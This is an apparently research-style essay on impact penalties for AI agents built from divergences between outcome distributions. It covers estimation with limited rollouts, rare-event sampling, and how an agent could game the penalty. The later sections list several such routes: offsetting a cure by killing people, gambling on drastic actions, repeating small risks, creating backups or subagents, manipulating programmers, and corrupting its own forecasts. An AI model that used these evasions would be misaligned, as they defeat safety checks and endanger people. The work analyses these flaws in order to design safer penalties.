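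In a second experiment, the forcing followed a yearly cycle for 100 years and then gained a slow trend. The Wasserstein distance from the first year's climate began to change within ten years of the trend's start, and 100 runs were enough to show this change. The Euclidean distance did not show the trend with 50 or 100 runs. It did with 1,000 or more, but its values did not reflect the steady growth of the forcing.

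These results support W1's main advantage over cell-by-cell measures in a chaotic system, but the evidence is limited. The model has three variables, whereas a description of the world might have billions, and the model's winter and summer differ greatly. The three variables also have a natural distance, so Robin and colleagues didn't need to decide what people value. An experiment on a rare catastrophe would be a much harder test.

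Later studies apply the method to more realistic data. *Evaluating the Performance of Climate Models Based on Wasserstein Distance* (Vissio, Lembo and colleagues, 2020) uses it to rank climate models by how closely their distributions match a benchmark. The ranking still depends on which climate variables and regions the user selects.

*Rediscover Climate Change during Global Warming Slowdown via Wasserstein Stability Analysis* (2023) examines the slowdown in warming early this century. It found fewer hot extremes and more cold ones in the central-eastern Pacific, although the region's mean temperature had no significant trend. An impact penalty that compared only average temperatures would have missed this change.

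Climate scientists also use KL divergence, which they call relative entropy, to measure predictability. The approach comes from Richard Kleeman's 2002 work. Tippett and colleagues apply it to rainfall, comparing its distribution given a particular pattern of sea surface temperatures with its long-run distribution. The relative entropy measures how much a forecaster loses by relying on the long-run distribution.

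An impact penalty based on KL(P‖Q) is the same quantity, with the agent's action in place of the sea temperatures. It measures how much worse a forecaster's predictions would be if they assumed the agent had done nothing. The penalty is practically zero for a butterfly's effect on next year's hurricanes, but it could be substantial for an agent that warmed an ocean, for as long as the ocean stayed warm.

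## How many simulated futures does each measure need?

In the climate experiments, 50 runs of each season were enough to tell winter from summer because the seasons differ greatly. But Action A changes the outcome of only 9 years in 10,000, and an agent computing its penalty has to detect that difference with a limited number of rollouts.

The simplest method is to run n rollouts with the action and n without it, then put the fractions of each set that end in each outcome into the divergence formula. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate.

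Plug-in estimates are usually too high. If the action changes nothing, the true total variation (TV) is zero, but the two sets of rollouts will still contain slightly different numbers of bad years. TV adds up absolute differences, so these errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. KL divergence, chi-squared and W1 have the same bias because they are all convex functions of the two distributions, and random errors in the input raise the average of a convex function. An agent using these estimates would therefore be penalized even for doing nothing.

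With 1,000 rollouts per sample, two samples from the same baseline have an average TV of about 0.011. This noise floor is twelve times A's true score of 0.0009. In 37% of cases, A's sample contains no catastrophe, so the agent has no sign that A is dangerous. The table shows results for more rollouts.

| | 1,000 of each | 10,000 of each | 100,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average TV if nothing has changed (A's true score is 0.0009) | 0.011 | 0.0034 | 0.0011 |
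| Average W1 if nothing has changed (A's true score is 9) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| Chance of an infinite KL(P‖Q) if nothing has changed | 9% | 23% | 0.005% |
| Chance of an infinite KL(P‖Q) for A | 57% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Chance that A's sample has no catastrophe | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |

TV's noise floor falls to A's true score only at about 140,000 rollouts with the action and as many without it. W1 separates A from inaction at 10,000 of each because it gives each extra catastrophe so much weight, but that weight also makes it erratic in small samples. With 1,000 rollouts of each, an action that changes nothing gets a W1 score of about 0.1 in 83% of cases. In the other 17% it scores 10 or more, which is above A's true score.

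### Total variation and the number of cells

The example has three outcomes, and TV becomes much harder to estimate as the number of outcomes grows. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) studies this problem for the L₁ distance, which is twice the TV. With K outcomes and n samples, where n is at least about K, the plug-in estimate has a worst-case error proportional to √(K/n).

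If all K cells are equally likely, the noise floor of TV is about 0.56 × √(K/n). With a thousand cells, reducing it to 0.0009 would take about 390 million rollouts with the action and as many without it. With far fewer rollouts than cells, the estimate is useless. Two samples of 1,000 from the same million equally likely cells have only about one cell in common, so their estimated TV is about 0.999, even though the true TV is 0.

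Jiao and colleagues also construct an estimator with a worst-case error proportional to √(K/(n ln n)), and prove that no estimator has a better rate. With it, a million rollouts give about the same accuracy as 14 million would without it. This improvement is worthwhile, but it makes no practical difference for the 10³⁰ cells that a hundred yes-or-no variables define.

Computing TV for each variable separately and taking the largest value needs far fewer rollouts, but it misses changes in how variables depend on each other. For twenty billion independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes", the noise floor is about 0.15 with 1,000 rollouts and about 0.005 with a million.

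Raw continuous measurements have to be grouped into cells before TV is estimated. Two rollouts almost never produce exactly the same temperature, so the two sets of samples share no values and the plug-in TV is 1 for every action, however large n is. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) cites a theorem by Devroye and Györfi that, for any method of estimating a distribution from samples, not only the plug-in, there is some distribution for which the estimate is always off by more than 0.25 in TV. An estimator can do better only by assuming something about the distribution, such as smoothness.

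### KL divergence and empty cells

The plug-in estimate of KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever some cell contains a rollout with the action but none without it. In the example, this can happen even when the action changes nothing. It is more likely with 10,000 rollouts than with 1,000, because a larger sample of rollouts with the action is more likely to include a catastrophe.

A common fix is to add a small constant to the baseline count of every cell, as *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) does. But for rare events, the choice of constant can determine the result. Suppose that 1,000 rollouts of A contain one catastrophe and 1,000 baseline rollouts contain none. If the constant is 1, the estimated chance of catastrophe is almost the same in both, and the catastrophe adds practically nothing to the score. If the constant is 0.01, the estimated ratio is 100 and the catastrophe adds 0.0046 nats,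 twice its true contribution.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a more general limit. If a method uses N samples from Q to compute a high-confidence lower bound on KL(P‖Q), and works for any P and Q, then the bound will rarely exceed ln N, even if the method knows P exactly.

The proof compares Q with a mixture that draws from P one time in N and from Q otherwise. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most ln N, because the mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under P. But with probability at least 1/4, all N samples from the mixture come from Q, and no method can then distinguish the mixture from Q. A method that is reliable for the mixture therefore can't report more than ln N for Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for the case where P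 is also known only from samples.

The ceiling is 6.9 nats for 1,000 rollouts and 13.8 for a million. Certifying that an action's divergence is at least 100 nats would take about 10⁴³ rollouts. The ceiling matters little to a designer who sets a limit of 0.1 nats and only needs to know that an action exceeds it.

Certifying that a divergence is *small* matters more for safety, but it is impossible without further assumptions. However many rollouts the agent examines, P could still give a tiny probability to an outcome that is impossible under Q, which would make KL(P‖Q) infinite. A designer has to rule this out by assumption, for example by fixing a minimum baseline probability for every cell.

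### Wasserstein distance in many dimensions

W1 needs no cells, and when outcomes lie on a single scale, its error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error shrinks more slowly when each outcome has more dimensions, or separate quantities describing it. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit Dudley with showing in the 1960s that for continuous outcomes in d > 2 dimensions, the distance between a sample and its source shrinks as n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving the error therefore takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many rollouts.

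*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) explains the slow rate by dividing a large cube into about as many small cubes as there are samples. Many of these contain no sample, so the probability in them has to move a distance comparable to a small cube's width. In ten dimensions with 1,000 samples, each small cube is half as wide as the large one, and with a million samples it is still a quarter as wide.

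These rates apply to outcomes that fill the whole space. Weed and Bach prove that the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be much lower than the number of variables. If three underlying factors determined a thousand recorded quantities, halving the error would take about 8 times as many rollouts. The error can also shrink quickly at first and then more slowly once the sample is large enough to show finer detail. *Estimating Certain Integral Probability Metric (IPM)* (2019) finds that for certain distances of this kind, estimating the distance is as hard as estimating the distribution itself, so a better formula would do little to reduce the number of rollouts needed.

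Heavy tails can slow convergence even in one dimension. If the loss exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5, n samples will often include nothing above n^(2/3), so the estimate leaves out what larger losses contribute to the mean. Fournier and Guillin show that the error then shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3), so halving it takes at least 8 times as many rollouts instead of 4.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares outcomes by a similarity score, has an error proportional to 1/√n for n rollouts, in any number of dimensions. In the numerical example, though, 1,000 rollouts are too few to measure A's score. With a Gaussian kernel of width 10, the noise floor is about 0.0095, more than seven times the true score.

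A dimension-free error is also less useful if the true score shrinks as dimensions are added. The 2009 paper on integral probability metrics gives an example with two normal distributions that have a variance of 2 and means that differ by 1 in every dimension. These distributions become easier to tell apart as dimensions are added, but for a kernel of width 1, the paper's formula gives an MMD of 0.29 in one dimension, 0.02 in ten and 0.0004 in twenty. With 1,000 samples from each distribution, the noise floor in ten dimensions is about 0.045, which is larger than the true MMD.

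### Smoothing and slicing

Smoothing the transport plan is one way to estimate a transport distance with fewer samples. The Sinkhorn method does this by adding a penalty, with weight ε, for plans that depart from pairing outcomes at random. The penalty spreads each outcome's probability over many destinations, so the result depends less on where the samples fall.

The raw smoothed cost is positive even between identical distributions (*Statistical optimal transport*, 2024). The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each distribution's smoothed cost to itself. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) proves that the error from estimating this divergence with n samples shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension, with a constant that grows as ε gets smaller.

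The amount of smoothing is therefore a compromise. With very little smoothing, the Sinkhorn divergence is close to the Wasserstein distance and needs almost as many samples. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) tested numerically how quickly the divergence between two samples from the same distribution approached zero as the samples grew. The rate was close to that of unsmoothed transport for ε below 1 and almost matched that of MMD for ε above 1. With unlimited smoothing, the Sinkhorn divergence becomes half the energy distance, which ranked A below B. A designer who smooths heavily to save rollouts could lose the ranking that was the reason for choosing W1.

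Smoothing penalties other than Sinkhorn's can also avoid the curse of dimensionality. *Sparse Regularized Optimal Transport without Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves a rate of n^(−1/2) in any dimension for a family of penalties for which the previous general bound was n^(−2/d) in five or more dimensions. With these penalties, one still has to choose how much to smooth.

Slicing avoids working in high dimensions by projecting all outcomes onto a line and computing the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance by sorting. The sliced distance is the average over many random lines, and the max-sliced distance uses the line that gives the largest result, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2024) describes. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) proves convergence rates that don't depend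 on the dimension, although their constants do.

Projecting onto a line requires outcomes to be points in an ordinary space of numerical features. If people set the ground distances by judging pairs of outcomes, those distances may not fit into any such space. The designer would then have to express the judgements by scaling the features, so that an outcome with a thousand deaths lies far from one with none along some axis.

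### Seeing no catastrophe

Smoothing and slicing help with high-dimensional outcomes but not with rare events, because no formula can recover an event that is missing from the sample. If n independent rollouts contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. This "rule of three" follows from setting the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%. After 1,000 rollouts of A without a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe under A could still be 0.003, which is 30 times the baseline and three times the true value.

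Measuring a probability accurately takes many more rollouts than bounding it. *SCARCE* (2026), which studies rare failures of AI systems, estimates that measuring a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% takes about ten million runs. By the same arithmetic, the baseline catastrophe in the example takes a million. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that for a robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000, one expected failure takes about 2,800 rollouts and a hundred take 280,000.

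Computing an impact penalty requires estimating a change in probability, which can be harder still. If an action doubles the chance of catastrophe from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the expected difference is twice its standard error only with about 120,000 rollouts with the action and another 120,000 without it.

Max-divergence depends only on the largest ratio, so it is especially sensitive to this noise. Researchers who audit differential privacy, which uses the same bound, have run into this problem. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes how one observation can make the estimated ratio infinite, and how two more trials could then leave no evidence of an increase. The usual remedy is to put a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval around each probability, then compare the low end of one with the high end of the other.

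Suppose 10,000 rollouts of each kind give 10 catastrophes under A and 1 under inaction. The 95% interval for A starts at 0.00048 and the one for inaction ends at 0.00056, so they overlap and don't establish an increase. With 100 and 10 catastrophes in 100,000 rollouts of each kind, the intervals establish an increase by a factor of at least 4.4. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) notes that one tool for testing the privacy bound needs millions of samples, which is too many for some uses. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves impossibility results for estimating such bounds from samples alone. Estimation is difficult mainly because the largest ratio may belong to an event too rare to have appeared in the samples.

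Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, uses only that fraction of the rollouts. With 1,000 rollouts, the worst 0.1% is a single rollout, so the estimate is the largest loss. A's true increase in CVaR is 8,991. Its estimated increase is 9,990 in 57% of cases and zero in 39%. In the remaining 4%, it is −9,990, because a catastrophe occurred only in the baseline sample. Unlike the other plug-in estimates, the estimate of CVaR itself is biased downwards. For the baseline, it averages 961, while the true value is 1,009.

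When losses have a finite variance, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) gives an error bound proportional to 1/(f√n), where f is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged and n is the number of rollouts. Averaging over the worst 0.1% instead of the worst 10% therefore takes 10,000 times as many rollouts for the same bound. The bounds are weaker for heavier tails. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) notes that one can bound the error in estimating where the tail begins without assuming anything about the tail's shape, but that bounding the error in the average loss within the tail requires such assumptions.

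### Making rare events common

Importance sampling changes the simulator so that catastrophes happen often, then corrects for the change by weighting each rollout by its original probability divided by its probability in the altered simulator. If the altered simulator produces catastrophes half the time instead of one time in 10,000, each catastrophe counts as 0.0002 of one. A thousand such rollouts can estimate the baseline chance of catastrophe to within about 3%, a precision that would take ten million ordinary rollouts.

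Yang, Mittal and colleagues' *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this to rare outputs of language models. They alter a copy of the model's weights until the rare output becomes common, draw samples from the copy, and reweight them. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where they could best check the answers, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting the training of the copy. Each estimate for the smaller model then took only 128 samples, but the estimates were rough, with 95% of them on average falling within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth.

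Their formula for the variance of such an estimate shows what can go wrong:

variance = (μ²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

μ is the true probability of the event, and r is its probability in the altered model. The χ² term is a chi-squared divergence between the ways the event happens in the original model and the ways it happens in the altered one. Making the event more common raises r, which reduces the first term, but the second can become very large if the altered model produces some routes to the event too often and others too rarely.

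Suppose half of the baseline catastrophes come from pandemics and half from power failures, and the altered simulator makes only the pandemics common. In 95% of samples of 1,000 rollouts, no catastrophic power failure appears. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value, and nothing in the sample looks wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that we cannot confirm coverage of unobserved routes from the observed weights. This is a particular danger for an impact penalty, because an action may increase risk by a route that contributed little risk in the baseline.

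Drawing some rollouts from the original simulator is a partial safeguard. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls this a defensive mixture. If half of the rollouts come from the original simulator, no weight can exceed 2, so a single unexpected catastrophe can't dominate the estimate. But 500 rollouts from that simulator would still be unlikely to include a catastrophic power failure.

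Splitting restarts the simulator from points partway to the rare outcome, without changing the simulator's probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires an epidemic to pass through four stages, each reached with a one-in-ten chance from the one before. Splitting simulates until some runs reach the first stage, starts many new runs from there, and repeats this for each later stage. The product of the fractions of runs that reach each stage estimates the overall probability, which is 0.0001 here. With 1,000 runs per stage and roughly independent errors, the estimate is accurate to within about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to match that accuracy.

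Splitting requires a way to recognise progress towards the catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the stages begin and end. Many failures of AI systems have no natural measure of progress, so *SCARCE* learns one from data. Neither approach helps with a catastrophe that arrives in a single step, without earlier signs.

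A third option is to fit a curve to the most extreme observations and extend it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for queries that might lead a language model to give dangerous instructions. A query has some probability of producing such an answer even if it never has, and they estimated this probability for each test query. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest probabilities, suitably transformed, fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values.

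When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. They warn that a fit to ten points is sensitive to chance and that a small test set may not reach the part of the tail where the theory applies.

This kind of forecast also needs a quantity that rises smoothly towards the catastrophe. A curve fitted to losses of 0 and 10 would not show that a loss of 10,000 was possible. The agent would get more information from a simulator that reported a probability of catastrophe for each rollout, instead of only whether one occurred.

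### Reducing and measuring the noise floor

Running the simulator with the same random numbers with and without the action can remove much of the noise. The variance of a difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Matched runs tend to rise and fall together, so they give a more precise difference. The aim is to estimate P and Q more accurately before comparing them, not to penalize the distance between matched futures.

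Suppose that matched runs, which share random numbers, end differently only where the action changes the outcome. An action that never changes the outcome then scores exactly zero, so sharing random numbers removes the noise floor. With 1,000 pairs, it also reduces the standard error of B's estimated TV from 0.015 to 0.007. But it doesn't make rare events easier to find, and in 41% of such samples none of A's extra catastrophes appears, so A scores zero too.

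They also depend on keeping the runs matched, and Klein and colleagues used separate streams of random numbers for this. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) computes each random number from the identity of the event that uses it, such as "person i meets person j at time t", so unrelated earlier events can't change the number. But no method of assigning random numbers can keep two chaotic futures alike. If action C changes the course of the weather, the matched runs end in unrelated outcomes and TV's noise floor returns to about 0.011.

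A permutation test measures the noise floor but does not reduce it. It pools all the rollouts, repeatedly shuffles the "action" and "no action" labels, and recomputes the score after each shuffle. These scores show what the measure returns when the labels mean nothing. If the action has changed nothing, every arrangement of the labels is equally likely, so the false-alarm rate is correct at any sample size, as *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) and *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explain. This assumes independent rollouts, so the test cannot simply be combined with shared random numbers.

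A designer could subtract the average shuffled score from the penalty, or penalize the agent only if its score exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. For TV with 1,000 rollouts of each kind, that threshold is about 0.026. B exceeds it in about 95% of samples and A in about 5%, no more often than doing nothing.

A better statistic can make the test much more sensitive. The 10,000 rollouts of each kind gave 10 catastrophes under A and 1 under inaction. If A and inaction had the same outcome distribution, each of the 11 catastrophes would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of 10 or more falling under A would be 12/2,048, or 0.6%. Counting catastrophes therefore gives good evidence against A even though the two confidence intervals overlapped, while TV at the same sample size has a noise floor nearly four times A's true score.

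### Errors in the world model

More rollouts bring the estimates closer to the world model's probabilities, but those probabilities may be wrong. If the model omits the mechanism by which A causes catastrophes, it will assign catastrophes the same probability, 0.0001, with and without A. A billion rollouts would then only make the agent more confident that A is harmless.

Jones and colleagues separate these two sources of error. Their method extrapolates from a few queries to many, but assumes that the queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. Yang and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they sample from the same language model whose behaviour they want to know, whereas an agent estimating its effect on the world has only a model of that world.

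By the triangle inequality, the error in a TV or W1 score is at most the distance between the true and modelled versions of P plus the distance between the true and modelled versions of Q. For TV, these two distances must add up to less than 0.0009 to guarantee that A's score is above zero. Errors that affect both distributions equally can cancel, so B's score is still right if the model overstates the chance of a bad year by 0.05 both with and without the action. KL divergence has no such general limit, since a tiny error in Q can make it infinite.

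Getting the model right for rare events takes real data, and the rule of three applies to that data too. Three hundred years of records without a catastrophe cannot rule out a yearly chance of 1%, which is a hundred times the baseline in the example. The model's probabilities for such events therefore come mostly from theory and its designers' assumptions. Running several models with different assumptions and taking the largest score gives some protection against wrong assumptions, but not against a mechanism that all the models leave out.

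## What would an agent do to keep each measure small?

An agent that subtracts a divergence from its objective has a reason to make P resemble Q. It can do this by doing nothing or by working carefully, with few side effects. But total variation (TV), KL divergence, W1, max-divergence and the rise in CVaR are all zero whenever P equals Q, however the agent made them equal. The agent could therefore cause a large change and then cancel it, which researchers call offsetting.

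### Cancelling a cure

Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics constant. Suppose about 8,000 people die each year in a city of a million, and a cure would prevent 2,000 of those deaths. If the outcome is the annual death total, the cure has a TV of almost 1, a KL divergence of about 270 nats and a W1 of 2,000 deaths. The agent could bring all three close to zero by killing 2,000 other people.

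Adjusting the penalty's weight μ does not help. Suppose u is 1 if the cure works and 0 otherwise, and R is TV. Doing nothing gives a total of 0, the cure alone gives about 1 − μ, and the cure followed by the killings gives about 1. The agent therefore prefers the killings at every positive μ. If μ is above 1, the cure alone scores worse than doing nothing, and only the cure followed by the killings scores better.

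One-sided measures avoid this case. With deaths as the loss, a penalty on the rise in CVaR does not increase when deaths fall, so it gives the agent no reason to cancel the fall.

Yudkowsky's oracle also offsets its effects when it destroys Florida because its answer prevented a hurricane. In an earlier version of the objection, the AI deploys nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto its baseline path. Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if u lies between 0 and 1, it will never accept an expected penalty above 1. The designer therefore needs a penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for such an intervention but stays below the gain in u for some useful actions.

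This reply works if the intervention leaves traces in the outcomes the penalty compares. Rebuilding the weather would probably disturb many other variables, but 2,000 quiet deaths might disturb very few. Adding causes of death, ages and hospital admissions to the description would force the agent to match those too. That makes offsetting harder, but the agent would still have a reason to do it.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

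Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting in 2018. In their gridworld, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and can move freely for 20 steps. It should take the vase off and stay put. An agent that offsets takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

They trained simple learning agents with several reachability and attainable utility penalties, each against three baselines, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty they tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that performed best.

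When the baseline was inaction from the start, most penalties led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty almost always behaved well, so these penalties caused the damage the task was meant to prevent. None of the eight weights helped, as the argument about μ would predict, because putting the vase back lost the agent no reward. The exceptions were mostly penalties that counted only irreversible losses. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so those penalties gave the agent nothing to offset.

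No penalty led agents to offset their actions when used with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, the new baseline is a world where it stays off, so putting it back counts as a further change. The starting state baseline also prevented offsetting here, because the vase was intact at the start, but elsewhere it led agents to take sushi away from a customer.

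The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people want. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

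They suggest going back to the baseline of inaction from the start and relying on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. For example, the agent could receive a reward for every step in which the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task done. Many tasks have no distinct finished state, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is unsolved, and suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and stopping the agent from interfering with those consequences but no others.

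Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. A robot that opened a door to fetch groceries would then have a reason to close it. Undoing a change from years ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on the change.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose comparing only futures in which the task succeeds. In their example, an AI gives stock market advice, and if people have become rich a year later, they announce that the advice was good. When the AI is off, a random device picks one of a thousand stocks, so success is still possible. The penalty compares futures where the AI is on with futures where it is off, counting only those that include the announcement.

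In the cancer cure example, Q would describe a city with the cure and 6,000 deaths a year, so killing 2,000 people would raise the score instead of lowering it. But this works only if success has a reasonable chance without the agent. A random message is very unlikely to contain a cure for cancer, and the rare futures in which a cure appears anyway may be unusual in other ways.

### Comparing whole histories

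Offsetting works best when the penalty looks only at the final state. If each outcome is a complete history, the record of a cure followed by 2,000 killings differs from the record of an ordinary year. The chain rule for KL divergence shows how the score builds up:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ E_P[ KL( P(xₜ | past) ‖ Q(xₜ | past) ) ]

Here xₜ is what happens at step t, and "past" is everything recorded before it. Each term measures how much the agent changes the next step, averaged over the histories its behaviour produces.

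If the record includes everything that affects what happens next, Q(xₜ | past) describes what follows when the agent does nothing for one step, which is the stepwise baseline. Under KL divergence on full histories, the stepwise scores therefore add up to the score against inaction from the start, so the two baselines agree.

Each step adds zero or more to the score, and doing nothing at a step adds zero. Once the cure exists, killing people to offset it can only add to the score. TV and max-divergence also never fall as the history gets longer, so neither gives the agent a reason to offset its earlier effects.

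W1 can still reward offsetting. If the distance between two histories is the sum of their differences at each step, a vase kept off the belt adds to the distance at every step after it would have broken in the baseline, and the agent can stop that growth by putting the vase back.

Comparing full histories does not solve the door problem, because closing the door is one more departure from inaction and can only raise the KL score. It also makes the ratio measures useless in a world without randomness. After the first visible departure from the baseline, TV is 1 and KL divergence is infinite, so the agent incurs no further penalty. The histories must also be detailed, because if they record only annual death totals, the agent can offset a cure by killing someone in the same year without changing the record.

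### Taking a drastic action with a small probability

An agent could also reduce its score by randomizing whether it takes a drastic action. If it takes the action with probability α and otherwise does nothing, the outcome distribution is (1 − α)Q + αP, where P and Q are the distributions with and without the action. This multiplies TV by exactly α and KL divergence by at most α.

The table applies this to an action that makes the catastrophe in the numerical example certain.

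| Measure | Taken for certain | One time in 100 | One time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| W1 | 9,998 | 100 | 1.0 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 9.2 | 0.037 | 0.00004 |
| Max-divergence | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.69 |
| Increase in CVaR (worst 0.1%) | 8,991 | 8,991 | 999 |

Action A is almost the same as making the catastrophe certain about one time in 1,100, which is why its TV and KL divergence scores are so low.

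Dilution reduces the expected gain in u by the same factor α. A TV or W1 penalty shrinks in proportion to the gain, so an agent that would reject the drastic action would also reject a diluted version. If the agent instead faced a fixed limit on the divergence, it could dilute the action until the divergence fell within the limit.

KL divergence gives the agent a reason to take a drastic action with a small probability, because the penalty shrinks faster than the expected gain as the probability falls. Suppose the action would add 5 to u, and μ is 1. Taking it for certain would incur a penalty of 9.2, so the agent would refuse. Taking it with a probability of 1.5% adds 0.075 to expected u and incurs a penalty of about 0.061, for a net gain of about 0.014. If the KL divergence of the full action is finite, any positive gain in u makes the action worth taking at some small enough probability.

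Max-divergence has the opposite effect. The first 1% chance of taking the action raises it by 4.6, and going from there to certainty raises it by only another 4.6. This discourages small gambles, but an agent that has already accepted a 1% risk has relatively little reason to stop there. The increase in CVaR is worse in this respect, because it stops growing once the chance of catastrophe reaches 0.001.

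Recalculating the penalty after the random draw would remove the advantage of a KL gamble. If the draw selected the drastic action, the agent would again face a penalty of 9.2 for a gain of 5, and would refuse. To keep the advantage, it would have to commit in advance, for example by building a machine that carries out the action without a further decision from the agent. The penalty for building the machine would have to account for what the machine might do.

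### Repeating a small risk

If an agent takes action A 1,000 times with independent outcomes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, compared with 9.5% without the agent. But each action has a TV of only 0.0009, so a limit of 0.001 per action would permit all of them.

| Measure | One use of A | Sum of 1,000 scores | Score for all 1,000 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0009 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
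| KL(P‖Q) | 0.0014 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| W1 (on total loss) | 9 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Max-divergence | 2.3 | 2,303 | 2,303 |
| Increase in CVaR (worst 0.1% of total loss) | 8,991 | 9.0 million | about 35,000 |

By the chain rule, KL scores add up exactly to the total, so a designer can track it with a running sum. For TV, the sum is only an upper bound and can be far too high. For example, 1,000 uses of action B add up to 50, although TV can't exceed 1. The CVaR scores add up to about 250 times the true total.

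A limit therefore has to cover the whole deployment, including every copy of the agent. Even then, a total TV limit of 0.05, which is just enough for one use of B, would also permit 55 uses of A, and these would raise the chance of catastrophe over that period from 0.5% to 5.4%. A KL limit that permits one use of B would permit only eight uses of A, and the equivalent W1 limit based on loss would permit none.

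Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that many low-impact AIs don't combine to have a large impact. They describe this as a patch for one problem that doesn't show there are no others.

### Investing in a world that is easier to leave alone

A budget for the whole deployment makes the agent plan ahead, which creates new problems. Arbital warns that an AI might use its first task to build a weather-control system so that its later tasks would disturb the weather less. Suppose building the system has a TV of 0.4 and lowers the TV of each later task by 0.05. If the agent minimizes the sum of these scores, building the system lowers the total when more than eight tasks follow. The AI might also manipulate its programmers into giving it tasks with less impact.

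A penalty that compares the world with its starting state can directly reward this kind of stasis. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents in SafeLife with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On boards where spawners kept creating new life at random, these agents would destroy the spawners to keep the board still, so the penalty made them more disruptive. A divergence from the full inaction distribution would count a board without spawners as a large change.

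An agent can also reduce its score by changing Q. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that if two AIs have the same task and each would take over if the other failed, either one could do nothing and the result would be almost the same. P is therefore nearly equal to Q for each AI, even if together they transform the world. A single AI could create this situation by building its own backup. The remedy is to define Q as the distribution of outcomes when all of the AIs do nothing, but the designer then has to know which systems to include.

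Penalties that measure only the agent's own abilities don't count those of a subagent it doesn't control. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's result that an agent can therefore get around a penalty on gaining power by creating such a subagent. A divergence between distributions of world states doesn't depend on whether the agent or the subagent acts, so creating a subagent would not by itself lower it.

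### Changing the forecast

All these scores come from the agent's own probabilities. If it changed its world model so that the chance of catastrophe under action A was 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the same as under inaction, every measure would give A a score of zero. It could get much the same result by raising the chance of catastrophe under inaction to 0.001, so that the disaster seemed just as likely without A.

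Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI that can modify itself might corrupt the part that estimates probabilities. An AI committed to low impact would arguably avoid this because it would want its future versions to have low impact too, but they do not find this argument fully reassuring. If the penalty refers to "the output of that box over there", the AI can physically alter the box. Even with a better definition, it might alter how the box's inputs are processed.

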